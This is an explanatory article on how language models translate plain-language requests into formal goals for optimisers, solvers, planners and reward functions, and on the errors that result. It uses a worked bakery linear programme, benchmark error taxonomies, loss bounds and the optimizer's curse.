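# Errors in goal extraction when language models pass problems to optimisers

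## How a request becomes a problem for an optimiser

Goal extraction is the step in which a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a formal goal for an optimiser. An optimiser is any program that searches for the best option under such a goal. Optimisers include mathematical solvers, which work out things like production schedules and delivery routes; planners, which put actions in order; and reinforcement learners, which learn a behaviour by trial and error, guided by a score. For decades human specialists wrote the optimiser's input, but since about 2022 researchers and software companies have been giving that job to language models, which sometimes misread the request.

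A formal goal is faithful if it expresses the problem that the request describes, whatever its notation. An unfaithful goal can still be mathematically valid, in which case the optimiser finds the best answer to a different problem. This is a silent failure because the program still returns a solution, and nothing in the output marks it as wrong.

### Why two programs share the work

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions about limited resources. In the talk *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, Udell (2026), a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for optimisation modelling, divides work on a real problem into modelling and solving, and identifies modelling as the bottleneck. Solvers are extremely reliable, but writing their input takes knowledge of the business, mathematics and solver code. The description of one power-grid problem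 that Udell cites is 64 pages long. Among commercial users of Gurobi, a leading solver, 81% hold advanced degrees. According to the announcement of Microsoft's *OptiMind*, a small language model for writing formulations, translating complex problems can take anywhere from a day to several weeks.

A language model can read the request in seconds, and it could also try to find the answer itself. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method called OPRO, in which the language model receives earlier solutions with their scores and proposes better ones. Its performance fell off beyond roughly 20 variables, where simple rules of thumb beat every language model tested on route-finding. Those models were of the GPT-4 generation. A 2025 system that trains a small model directly on such problems gets within 1–8% of the optimum on seven hard problem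 types. Still, benchmarks from 2024 and 2026, reviewed in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), show direct solving getting sharply worse as the problems grow.

The more lasting reason for the split is probably that a solver can handle millions of variables and prove that no better option exists, while an answer straight from a language model comes without a proof. People can also inspect the formal model. But as Peran and colleagues note, the solver's guarantee holds only when the formulation is correct. Splitting the work therefore leaves translation as the step where an error can enter without being caught later.

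### From the request to the reported answer

For example, the owner of a small bakery might ask a language model to plan next week's baking for the highest profit. A batch of loaves takes one hour in the oven and a batch of cakes takes two, and the oven is free for 40 hours. Either kind of batch takes one hour of labour, and the staff have 30 hours. A batch of loaves sells for 40 and costs 20 to make, while a batch of cakes sells for 90 and costs 60. The bakery has promised a school at least 10 batches of loaves.

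The language model receives this text and returns an extracted goal, which is still close to ordinary language. The model names the variables, the quantities that the optimiser may choose (here, x batches of loaves and y batches of cakes), and lists the known numbers, or parameters. It also identifies the objective, the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and the constraints, the conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. OptiMUS, the Stanford system that Udell presents, does this in a separate first pass and labels everything else in the request "background".

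Even this tiny request leaves some information out. The owner gave prices and costs, so the language model has to subtract to find a profit of 20 on a batch of loaves and 30 on a batch of cakes. The owner also didn't say that the bakery cannot make a negative number of cakes, but the formal model needs that constraint. Realistic requests leave out much more. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling power stations, where the description includes a cost for starting a station up. To apply that cost correctly, the formal model needs a yes-or-no variable for every station and every hour, plus a constraint that forces the variable to "yes" whenever the station goes from off to on.

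Next comes the formal model: the variables, objective and constraints in mathematical notation. For the bakery it reads:

- maximise 20x + 30y (profit)
- subject to x + 2y ≤ 40 (oven)
- x + y ≤ 30 (labour)
- x ≥ 10 (school)
- y ≥ 0 (no negative cakes)

Every expression here is linear, so this is a linear programme, which efficient algorithms can solve. A large problem of this kind could become very hard to solve if the variables had to be whole numbers, though the bakery's best plan happens to come out in whole batches anyway. Xiao and colleagues also distinguish concrete models, with the numbers written in as above, from abstract ones, which use symbols and take the numbers from a separate data file. Industry mostly uses abstract models because a company can rerun them with new data.

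The language model then turns the formal model into code, usually a short Python program that declares the variables to the solver and adds the objective and constraints one by one. Some systems write the mathematics and the code in a single step. OptiMUS handles one clause at a time and shows the language model only the variables and parameters that clause needs, which keeps long problems manageable.

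Running the code passes the problem to the solver as coefficients and limits. The solver has no access to the owner's request and doesn't interpret the labels "oven" and "school". It returns a status and, if it has found a solution, the values of the variables and the objective. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the language model, which revises the program and runs it again. Luo, Xu and colleagues built a system called OptiCycle to study this loop (*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, 2026). Its Python session stays open between attempts, so the language model can repair an indexing mistake or change one constraint without starting over.

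Finally, the system reports an answer, here "bake 20 batches of loaves and 10 of cakes, for a profit of 700". In benchmarks, the answer is often much less detailed. Luo and colleagues' systems submit only the optimal value, or the word "infeasible" or "unbounded".

*Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models*, by Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the traditional process as a long exchange between a human specialist and a decision-maker. They check the finished model and its solutions against the real problem, and return to earlier steps if these don't match. An automated pipeline can run from request to answer without that exchange. According to the paper, the resulting solution may be optimal for the generated model but poor for the actual decision.

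### What "optimal" means

A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint. For the bakery, the feasible plans fill a four-sided region on a graph of x against y. When a linear programme has a bounded region like this one, at least one corner is a best plan, so comparing the corners is enough to find one.

| Corner (x, y) | Limits that meet there | Profit 20x + 30y |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | school, no cakes | 200 |
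| (30, 0) | labour, no cakes | 600 |
| (20, 10) | oven, labour | 700 |
| (10, 15) | oven, school | 650 |

The best plan is (20, 10), with a profit of 700. It uses all 40 oven hours and all 30 labour hours, and exceeds the school's order by ten batches. Cakes earn more per batch but take twice the oven time, so baking as many cakes as possible (10, 15) earns 50 less.

A short proof confirms this without the graph. Multiplying the oven and labour constraints by 10 and adding them gives 10(x + 2y) + 10(x + y) ≤ 400 + 300, which simplifies to 20x + 30y ≤ 700. The left side is the profit, so no plan that respects both limits can earn more than 700. For linear programmes, solvers use a bound of this kind to establish that a solution is optimal. The proof uses no information about bread beyond the profit formula and two of the inequalities. If the language model had written down a different formula,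 the solver could have found an equally valid proof for that one.

Not every formal model has a best plan. If the school wanted at least 35 batches of loaves, the staff's 30 hours could not cover the order, so no plan would meet every constraint and the model would be infeasible. If the model lacked both the oven and the labour limit, profit could grow without limit and the model would be unbounded. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* defines a status for each of these outcomes, and each definition concerns the model that the solver received. OPTIMAL means that the "model was solved to optimality", within numerical tolerances. INFEASIBLE and UNBOUNDED mean that the solver has proved the model infeasible or unbounded, respectively. The entry for UNBOUNDED adds that this status does not establish whether a feasible solution exists.

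Some statuses are more useful warnings than others. An owner who reads "unbounded" can tell that something has gone wrong, because no bakery earns unlimited profit. "Infeasible" is a reason to check the model, though the school's order might really be too big. "Optimal" gives no warning, because the solver can return it whether or not the model matches the request.

### Planners and reinforcement learners

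A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) uses the example of a delivery truck. The packages start in warehouses, the goal is to get each one to its destination, and the available actions are loading, unloading and moving. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), divides the problem into two files. The domain file holds the general rules, including what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The problem file holds the objects, the starting state and the goal. The language model writes one or both files, and a classical planner searches for the plan. A misreading of the request can therefore affect the goal, the starting state or the rules.

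A reinforcement learner tries out behaviour, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it to earn a higher score. The formula for the score, called the reward function, plays the same role as profit in the bakery example. Text2Reward, a system reviewed in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), uses a language model to write this formula as a Python function from a goal in plain words, with a person in the loop. Eureka, an influential successor, generates reward code from a task description and refines it repeatedly. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats each candidate formula as a move in a tree search and feeds the training results back to the language model. The learner returns a trained behaviour and a score, with no equivalent of the status "optimal", and the score comes from the same formula that may contain the misreading.

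### From a competition to agents

The modern line of work on solvers starts with NL4Opt, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NL4Opt Competition*, set out to let non-experts use solvers by describing their problems in words. They and their co-workers wrote 1,101 word problems, all of them linear programmes roughly the size of the bakery problem. In the first task, entrants labelled pieces of the text, such as the objective's name or the limit in a constraint. In the second, they were given correct labels and generated the formulation. The best team scored 0.899 on the second task, against 0.610 for the organisers' baseline, on a measure that compares each objective and constraint with the experts' version.

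The organisers then gave the same problems to ChatGPT, without labels or special training. It scored 0.927, which made the labelling stage look unnecessary. They cautioned that their problems were simpler than real ones, and most later work has focused on harder problems.

One approach divides the modelling among several calls to a language model. OptiMUS and Chain-of-Experts both have separate formulator and programmer roles. OptiMUS calls its roles in a fixed order, while Chain-of-Experts adds a "Conductor" that decides which role goes next. Later versions and rival systems added retrieval, which fetches relevant material from a store of documents. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that LEAN-LLM-OPT uses retrieval to handle long descriptions and external data.

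Another approach is to train the language model itself. ORLM fine-tuned open models on thousands of partly machine-made problems, because expert-written examples are scarce and expensive. LLMOPT, from 2025, trained its model to write a fixed five-part formulation (sets, parameters, variables, objective, constraints) before any code. SIRL, also from 2025, ran the generated programs with the solver during training and rewarded the language model according to the results.

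By 2026 the two approaches had begun to merge into agents, which decide when to run the solver and what to change afterwards. *PEARL* (2026) presents an agent that builds its optimisation model over several turns using a learned policy, whereas earlier systems followed hand-written rules about when to retry. Luo and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged. Letting a 9-billion-parameter model run and revise its own code raised its average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 46% to 65%. Keeping a separate, editable formulation beside the code added about two more percentage points, though it did not help every model they tried.

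The tasks have also grown. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) built *ORAgentBench* from research papers, industrial cases and older benchmarks. In each of its 107 tasks, an agent gets a written brief and a folder of data files and must deliver a usable decision, which a hidden program checks against the operational rules. The fourteen agents tested ran on models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the best passed 35.51% of the tasks.

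Commercial use has been slower. In a Gurobi survey of commercial optimisation users (2025), 6% said they combined optimisation with generative AI and another 24% said they were experimenting. Gurobi now offers its own agents, including the Modeler, which is still in beta. Quintero writes in *Making Mathematical Optimization More Accessible with AI-Guided Workflows* that the Modeler works through the requirements and assumptions with the user and helps write acceptance tests before it develops the model.

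## What gets misread

Because the language model writes both a formal model and code, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, define faithfulness as two separate matches. The formal model must express the problem in the request, and the code must carry out the formal model. With P for the request, M for the formal model and S for the solver code, they write:

R(P, M, S) = R_sym(P, M) ∧ R_imp(M, S)

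Each term is 1 if the match holds and 0 if it fails. The sign ∧ means "and", so a single failed match makes the whole output unfaithful.

If the language model writes the bakery's school order as x ≤ 10 instead of x ≥ 10, the formal model no longer matches the request, even if the code follows it exactly. If the language model writes x ≥ 10 correctly but leaves that line out of the Python program, the error is only in the code. Someone who reviews only the mathematics could catch the reversed sign but not the missing line.

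Code can look different from the formal model and still match it. Some solver interfaces expect a quantity to minimise, so a programmer may maximise the profit 20x + 30y by minimising −20x − 30y, which leads to the same plan.

A correct answer doesn't show that either match holds. The bakery's best plan already includes 20 batches of loaves, so the profit would still be 700 if the school's order were missing. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) describe a real case, an aircraft-assignment problem with four constraints. The language model missed two of them, the capacity limit and the rule that each decision must be yes or no, and added a constraint that didn't belong. The solver's answer was still optimal.

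### Four families of error

Li and colleagues needed a list of possible errors for an automatic detector. Their operations-research experts distinguished 83 types, grouped by the part of the output where the error begins: the objective, the variables, the constraints or the implementation in code. Some types are rare or specialised. When the researchers tried to plant each type in 484 benchmark problems, they found suitable places for only 58 of the 83.

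The simplest objective error is a reversed direction, where a plan to buy electricity at the lowest cost becomes a plan to buy it at the highest. The result can still satisfy every constraint, so it looks like a working schedule even though it uses the most expensive generators. A substituted objective is harder to spot. A company that delivers chilled food may want to keep its longest route short, to limit overtime and the risk of spoilage, while the formal model minimises total distance. With two vans, the model would select routes of 10 and 2 km over two routes of 7 km, because the total is lower, even though the longest route is 3 km longer. In the bakery example, maximising revenue (40x + 90y) instead of profit would be a similar error.

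Units cause errors too. A data centre pays for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, so the cost of a time slot is the price times the power times the length of the slot. If the formal model omits the length and the slots last 15 minutes, every electricity cost comes out four times too high. When electricity is the only cost, the cheapest plan stays the same, because the error multiplies every plan's cost by four. If the objective also includes a penalty for late jobs, the solver will delay jobs too much to save on electricity.

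The objective family also covers confusion between preferences and rules. A factory may want to fill its orders first and then balance the work across its production lines as far as possible. If the language model writes that all lines must carry equal loads, the solver will accept higher costs or late deliveries to achieve a balance that was only a preference, and it may find no feasible plan. The opposite error turns a rule into a preference. Suppose the level in a chemical tank must never fall below its safety stock, but the formal model only charges a penalty for each missing unit. The cheapest plan will then break the safety rule whenever a missing unit saves more than the penalty.

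Variable errors change what the optimiser can choose. In a problem about where to open warehouses, each site needs a variable that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). If the formal model also allows values in between, the optimiser can open 0.4 of a warehouse at 0.4 of the fixed cost. Another variable error is to leave out a dimension, such as time. A monthly production plan needs a separate quantity for each month, and a formal model with a single total cannot represent how stock carries over from one month to the next.

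The language model may also leave out a constraint that links two variables. To make shipments depend on whether a warehouse is open, the formal model needs a constraint such as x ≤ My, where x is the amount shipped, y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and M is the most the warehouse could ship. When y is 0, x must then be 0. Without this constraint, the cheapest plan may keep the warehouse closed to avoid the fixed cost but still ship goods from it.

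Many constraint errors come from misreading a word or two. If a machine must run in exactly one mode in each period, its 0-or-1 mode variables must add up to 1. A language model that reads "exactly one" as "at most one" writes a sum of 1 or less, which allows periods with no mode. Reading it as "at least one" would allow several modes at once. Other errors preserve a total but lose the rule for how it is distributed. A repair that must run for five consecutive days becomes a repair on any five days in the month. A rule that every customer's demand must be met becomes a rule that total shipments equal total demand, so one customer can receive too much while another gets nothing.

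An implementation error begins in the code, when the formal model is already right. For example, a formal model of production may contain the equation

stock this month = stock last month + production − demand

If the program creates variables for stock and production but never adds the equation linking them, the solution can include stock that was never produced. Similarly, if a loop is missing, capacity limits that should hold for every factory in every month may apply in only one month. Some implementation errors happen after the solver has finished. For example, a program that replans every week might solve this week's model correctly and then print last week's plan.

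When code copies a mistake from the formal model, Li and colleagues count it once, in the family where it began. A reversed direction is therefore an objective error if it is already in the formal model, and an implementation error if it first appears in the code.

### Which errors appear in real outputs

Li and colleagues gave the 484 problems to 13 language models to see which families of error occur in practice. Nine were general models, including DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, and four had extra training in optimisation modelling, among them ORLM, LLMOPT and SIRL. Experts then labelled all 6,292 outputs by hand. One output can have errors from several families.

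| Family | Types in the taxonomy | Outputs with such an error | Share of all outputs | Count and share without Qwen3-4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | 92 | 1.5% | 79 (1.4%) |
| Variable | 18 | 1,126 | 17.9% | 1,032 (17.8%) |
| Constraint | 31 | 571 | 9.1% | 531 (9.1%) |
| Implementation | 16 | 675 | 10.7% | 278 (4.8%) |

The last column excludes Qwen3-4b, the smallest model in the group, because it produced 397 of the 675 implementation errors. Without that model, implementation errors drop from second place to third. ORLM produced 35 of the 92 objective errors, but objective errors were rarer than both variable errors and constraint errors for each of the 13 models.

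These counts are evidence against the idea that language models mainly mistake what to maximise or minimise. Part of the reason may be that most problems have one objective but several variables and constraints, so there are more chances to get a variable or constraint wrong. The problems also make the objective easy to find. In NL4Opt, which supplied 69 of the 484 problems, the text names the objective. Li and colleagues also kept only problems that their experts considered "materially unambiguous" for modelling. The low count therefore shows that language models can usually copy down an objective that the request states plainly, but it is weak evidence about requests that leave the objective vague or unstated.

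The variable count of 1,126 also needs some caution, because this family includes redundant and interchangeable variables, which slow the solver but often leave the problem unchanged. The experts labelled outputs only by family, so the count doesn't separate these from more serious errors. The border between families is also partly a matter of convention. Refai and Ahmed treat a missing yes-or-no restriction as a missing constraint, while Li and colleagues would call it a variable error. The group of models leaves out stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors to study.

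Other research on well-specified problems mostly finds the errors in the constraints. The system in *SemOPT* (2026) searches through alternative formulations for a better one, and 28 of its 40 remaining errors were in the mathematical model. Constraint errors were the largest group among these, and only four errors were in the objective. The paper's explanation is that constraints express the requirements that a description only implies. Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two open models on four problems and found that solver performance depended mainly on how many of the true constraints the language model had written and how accurate they were.

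In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large-scale problems, the most common faults in the generated programs were wrong or missing constraints and violations of the required input or output format. Constraint errors made up 39.1% of the labels for Claude Opus 4.6. Implementation errors were the largest category for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, so coding mistakes are not limited to small models like Qwen3-4b.

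Results differ when the task starts from a business brief. *OR-License* (2026) tests agents on whole projects, in which they must work out the right problem from a client's requirements before solving it. Two categories, one for objectives and preferences and the other for uncertainty and the information available to the decision-maker, together made up 69.0% of Grok 4.6's errors and 70.5% of Muse Spark 1.3's. The share for objectives alone must be lower, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model, since 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors were in ordinary constraints. Still, the contrast suggests that objective errors are rare in the older benchmarks at least partly because the problems in them come with the objective already decided.

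### How the mistranslations happened

The four families show where an error occurs but don't explain why the language model made it. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* looks for the causes of one kind of failure, answers that break the rules of the problem. Three language models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote programs for 100 problems, including puzzles, schedules and routes. Each program ran on many sets of data. The audit covers programs that passed a formal model to CP-SAT, a solver in Google's OR-Tools software.

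To check an answer, the researchers fixed its values inside a trusted reference model and tested whether that model still had a solution. If it had none, even though the original problem was solvable, they ruled the answer infeasible. CP-SAT only returns answers that satisfy the model it receives, so when an answer is infeasible, the generated model must have allowed something that the reference model forbids. If the generated model is merely too strict, its answers still satisfy the real rules, but they may be worse than the true optimum, or there may be no answer at all.

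The researchers counted 837 infeasible answers. They examined the 12 problems with the most, which accounted for 750 of these answers, and traced every one to a mistranslation of the problem text. They describe four mechanisms, M1 to M4.

M1, associative recall, accounts for 16%. The language model recognises a familiar type of problem and writes the usual formulation for that type, including requirements that don't apply. In the Travelling Purchaser problem, a buyer has to collect all the goods on a list and may skip any city where there is nothing to buy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour of every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem.

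M2, attention drift in long descriptions, is the largest group, at 38%. The language model omits one or two of the constraints in the description, which contains between four and ten, often spread over several paragraphs. If the language model includes seven out of nine, CP-SAT solves the seven-constraint model and returns the status "optimal", and only the check against all nine exposes the error. This happened in a rehearsal-scheduling problem and in a puzzle called Coin Grid, where 25 answers from each of the three language models failed. The system sends error messages back to the language model for up to four rounds of repair, but an omitted constraint causes no error message.

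M3, ambiguity about the output format, accounts for 36%. In kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors swap donors in a cycle, and some patient–donor pairs go unmatched. All three language models recorded an unmatched pair as giving a kidney to itself. The reference model doesn't allow that notation for "no exchange", so it rejected the answers.

M4, misreading special values in the data, makes up the remaining 10%. In a route-finding problem named after the video-game character Mario, a table lists the fuel needed to travel between locations. GPT-5.3-Codex took a zero to mean that no route existed, but in this dataset it means that the move uses no fuel.

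M3 and M4 are only partly the language model's fault, because the descriptions rarely specify how to record an unmatched pair or what a zero means. A human programmer could easily have guessed wrong too. Only M1 and M2, just over half of the audited cases, are clear misreadings of information stated in the text.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. The researchers generally assigned one main mechanism to each problem, and their counts for the 12 problems add up to 736, not 750. The hundreds of cases come from only 24 pairings of a language model with a problem, and a program with a mistranslation can repeat it on every set of data. The examples for M1 and M4 also fit the verdict poorly. Requiring a visit to every city, or banning free moves, makes a model too strict, which by the paper's reasoning shouldn't produce an infeasible answer. For the Travelling Purchaser, the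 researchers attribute half of the cases to M2, because the programs also failed to link purchases properly to the cities visited. That failure seems a better explanation for the rejections.

The audit can't show how often language models get the objective wrong. Of the 100 problems, 58 have no objective and require only an answer that obeys the rules. In the other 42, a wrong objective on its own would lead to an answer that obeys the rules but is inferior, and the researchers counted such answers separately.

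All three language models made mistakes on five of the 12 problems, and these five accounted for about 60% of the cases. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the problem descriptions cause the mistakes, through long lists of constraints, unclear output formats or a resemblance to a famous problem. If so, a different language model may well make the same mistake when given the same description.

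## What an optimiser does with a misread goal

The table uses the bakery problem to show what happens when an optimiser receives a misread goal. The first row is the correct model, where profit is 20x + 30y for x batches of loaves and y batches of cakes. Each later row changes that model in one or two places, and a solver would still return "optimal" for all of them.

| What the language model wrote | Plan returned | Figure reported | True profit |
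|---|---|---|---|
| The correct model | (20, 10) | 700 | 700 |
| Revenue (40x + 90y) instead of profit | (10, 15) | 1,750 | 650 |
| A cake profit of 300 instead of 30 | (10, 15) | 4,700 | 650 |
| No cakes in the objective (20x) | (30, 0) | 600 | 600 |
| "Minimise" instead of "maximise" | (10, 0) | 200 | 200 |
| Whole objective multiplied by 100 | (20, 10) | 70,000 | 700 |
| No school order | (20, 10) | 700 | 700 |
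| No school order, and revenue instead of profit | (0, 20) | 1,800 | 600, with no bread for the school |
| School order reversed (x ≤ 10) | (10, 15) | 650 | 650 |
| No oven limit | (10, 20) | 800 | None, as the plan needs 50 oven hours |

An owner can't reliably tell from the reported figure which errors matter. The owner would probably distrust a weekly profit of 70,000, but the plan behind it is right. When the language model leaves cakes out of the objective, minimises profit or reverses the school order, the figure is the plan's real profit, so an owner who adds it up by hand gets the same number. To notice the error, the owner would have to know that a better plan exists. Benchmarks can detect such cases because they store the right answer. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), a study of the solver models that language models write, has a separate category for runs that end in "optimal"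 with the wrong objective value. Li and colleagues tell their error detector to look for objective terms that are missing or have the wrong sign.

Leaving out the school's order is harmless at present prices only because the best plan meets it anyway. If the profit on a batch of cakes rises from 30 to 45, the faithful model returns (10, 15), for a profit of 875. The model without the order returns (0, 20), for a profit of 900, so the bakery earns an extra 25 by breaking its promise to the school. A company that reruns the faulty model every week could use it for months before the error affected the plan, which is one reason to test a model by changing its numbers.

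Using revenue instead of profit costs the bakery 50 but keeps the promise, and dropping the order alone costs nothing. When the two errors combine, the plan at today's prices is (0, 20). Both rows without the order assume that the formal model still has x ≥ 0. If that limit were missing too, the revenue version would be unbounded, because swapping two batches of loaves for one of cakes takes no extra oven time and adds 10 to revenue. The solver could keep swapping after the loaves had run out.

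### How much a wrong objective can cost

When only the objective is wrong, there is a simple limit on the damage. Let f(p) be the true value of a plan p, and let f(p) + d(p) be its value under the misread objective, so that d is the error. Let b be the truly best plan and c the plan that the optimiser chooses. Because c has the highest value under the misread objective, and b was also available,

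f(c) + d(c) ≥ f(b) + d(b)

Rearranging this gives

f(b) − f(c) ≤ d(c) − d(b)

The left side is the true loss. It is at most the error on the chosen plan minus the error on the best plan.

When the optimiser maximises revenue instead of profit, the error in the objective is the cost of baking, 20x + 60y. This cost is 1,100 for the chosen plan (10, 15) and 1,000 for the best plan (20, 10), so the bound on the loss is 100. The actual loss is 50. The difference between the bound and the actual loss always equals the chosen plan's margin over the best plan under the misread objective, here 1,750 − 1,700 = 50.

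The bound depends on how much the error differs between two plans, so a large error can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the language model forgot the bakery's rent, the reported profit would be wrong every week, but the optimiser would still pick the right plan. Multiplying the whole objective by 100 doesn't change the ranking either.

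In practice nobody knows which plan is truly best, so a bound that holds for all plans would be more useful. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could cause catastrophes, if the error is between −ε and ε on every option, the loss is at most 2ε. This follows from the inequality above, since d(c) is at most ε and d(b) is at least −ε. According to the same analysis, an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger on the options that optimisation reaches. In the bakery, someone who tested only the plan (10, 0) would find that revenue and profit differ by 200, but they differ by 1,100 at the plan the solver picks.

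One option with a huge overestimate is enough to ruin the result. A lemma in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) shows how to limit the damage. If the optimiser picks the option with the highest estimated value minus a margin for error, the loss is at most twice the margin on the truly best option, however badly the others are overestimated. This requires every option's margin to be at least as large as the error in its estimate. A language model that has mistaken revenue for profit has not detected the error that the margins would need to cover.

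### When the constraints are wrong

The derivation assumes that the best plan and the chosen plan belong to the same feasible set. A misread constraint changes that set, so the bound can fail in either direction.

If the formal model is too strict, it may exclude the best plan. If the school's order is reversed to x ≤ 10, the objective is still correct and d is zero everywhere, so the formula would imply no loss. The bakery still loses 50, because the reversed constraint excludes the best plan, (20, 10).

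If the formal model is too loose, the chosen plan may be impossible to carry out. Without the oven limit, the solver returns (10, 20) and a profit of 800, an apparent gain of 100 over the true optimum. Removing a constraint can never lower the best value the solver finds, so a plan that breaks an omitted constraint tends to look like an improvement.

Tiny errors in a constraint can have large effects. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) solved 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a standard collection of test problems. They then made random changes of 0.01% to the inequality-constraint coefficients that looked like measured quantities. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution broke some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. For one constraint in PILOT4, the worst-case violation was 450% of the limit.

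The likely reason is that large terms in these constraints almost cancel. If two terms of about a million leave a difference of 23, an error of 0.01% in one of them is 100, more than four times the difference. Optimal plans also tend to use up their limits, which leaves no room for error. The bakery's best plan takes all 40 oven hours, so if a batch of cakes needs 2.2 hours instead of 2, the plan runs two hours over.

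Ben-Tal and Nemirovski studied imprecise data. A misread request is a different kind of error, usually larger but confined to one or two places. Their results don't predict how often a misreading will break a plan, but they do show that a small error in a constraint isn't necessarily safe. For the NETLIB problems, once they had decided which numbers to treat as uncertain, they could protect the plans against such errors with almost no loss in the objective.

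### Why plans jump, and why they go to extremes

One error in a linear programme can have no effect on the plan, while a slightly larger one changes the whole plan. Suppose the language model gets everything right except the profit on a batch of cakes, which is 30. For any value between 20 and 40, the solver returns the correct plan (20, 10). Above 40 it returns (10, 15), and below 20 it returns (30, 0). Misreading the profit as 39 therefore changes nothing, but misreading it as 41 removes ten batches of loaves and adds five of cakes. Any larger value gives that same plan, so misreading the profit as 300 is no worse for the bakery than misreading it as 41.

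The plan jumps because a linear objective gives every extra batch the same value. If replacing some loaves with cakes improves the objective, replacing more improves it further, until the plan reaches a constraint at a corner. At exactly 40, the plans (20, 10) and (10, 15) tie with each other and with every plan on the line between them. If the price of cakes fell as the bakery sold more of them, the best plan could lie partway along that line, and a small error would move it only a little.

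Corners also tend to use few of the available options. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that in 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest adequate diet. The problem had 77 foods and nine equations, so a corner could include at most nine foods.

Dantzig, who had invented the simplex method that the clerks were testing, used it in the early 1950s to plan his own weight-loss diet. He gave a computer data on more than 500 foods, limited the calories, and maximised the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The first menu was plausible except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data source had listed as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because, his doctor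 told him, most people have the sense not to eat too much. He then allowed at most three cubes, and the next menu had two pounds of bran a day. After he limited the bran, the menu had two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Dantzig's wife then put him on a diet she had devised, and he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar came from a wrong number in the objective and the bouillon from a missing constraint, but the optimiser treated both errors alike. The model left out salt, so the optimiser would accept any amount of it for a slightly fuller stomach. Similarly, when cakes earn 45, the optimiser drops the school's whole order for a gain of 25. Researchers have proved theorems about goals that omit something people value. The damage isn't inevitable, since pursuing the objective may happen to provide the omitted thing too, as it does with the school's loaves at the original prices. But an error is harder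 to spot in a plan for (10, 15), which looks sensible, than in one that calls for 500 gallons of vinegar, as Dantzig's did.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

In the examples so far, the error is a fixed misreading. Often, though, a request leaves out a number and the language model has to guess it. *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) gives the example of a marketing brief which says that cancer specialists respond well to clinical content. The language model must invent a coefficient for "well" before the problem can be optimised, and Mishra points out that the main systems choose a single value and solve once.

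When many options are scored by guesswork, the highest estimate is probably too high. Suppose ten plans are each really worth 100, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 115. With a hundred plans it will be about 125, according to the figures in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and warned that decision-makers who take such estimates at face value should expect disappointment.

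We can use the loss bound to prove that the winner's average error is zero or more. A true loss can't be negative, so d(c) − d(b) can't be negative either, and the winner's error is at least as large as the error on the truly best option. That option's error averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the guesses. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives essentially this argument.

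A plan can be overrated without being a bad choice. If ten plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is picked, and the harm comes from relying on the inflated estimate. An owner who is promised 115 might turn down a sure 110 and then receive 100.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the 2006 paper gives figures for three evenly spaced options with the same normal errors. When the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the winner is overrated by 8.5 on average if the options are equal, by 5.4 if they are 10 apart and by 2.1 if they are 20 apart. At 20 apart, the best option wins 92% of the time. The 2006 paper had put the last two overestimates at only 2.2 and 0.5 because of a mistake in the simulation.

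Errors shared across plans matter less than independent ones. Suppose two equally good plans each have an estimate that is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the plan with the higher estimate is overrated by 5 on average. If both errors come from the same wrong number, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, and the average overrating is zero. A language model that misreads the price of flour makes roughly this kind of shared error if every plan uses a similar amount of flour.

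When some of the differences between estimates are real, part of the winner's lead is real too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the best one, gives the average overestimate on a fresh set of tests as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum for that number of options (1.54 for ten). If σ is 10 and half of the variance is real, the winner of ten is overrated by about 7.7.

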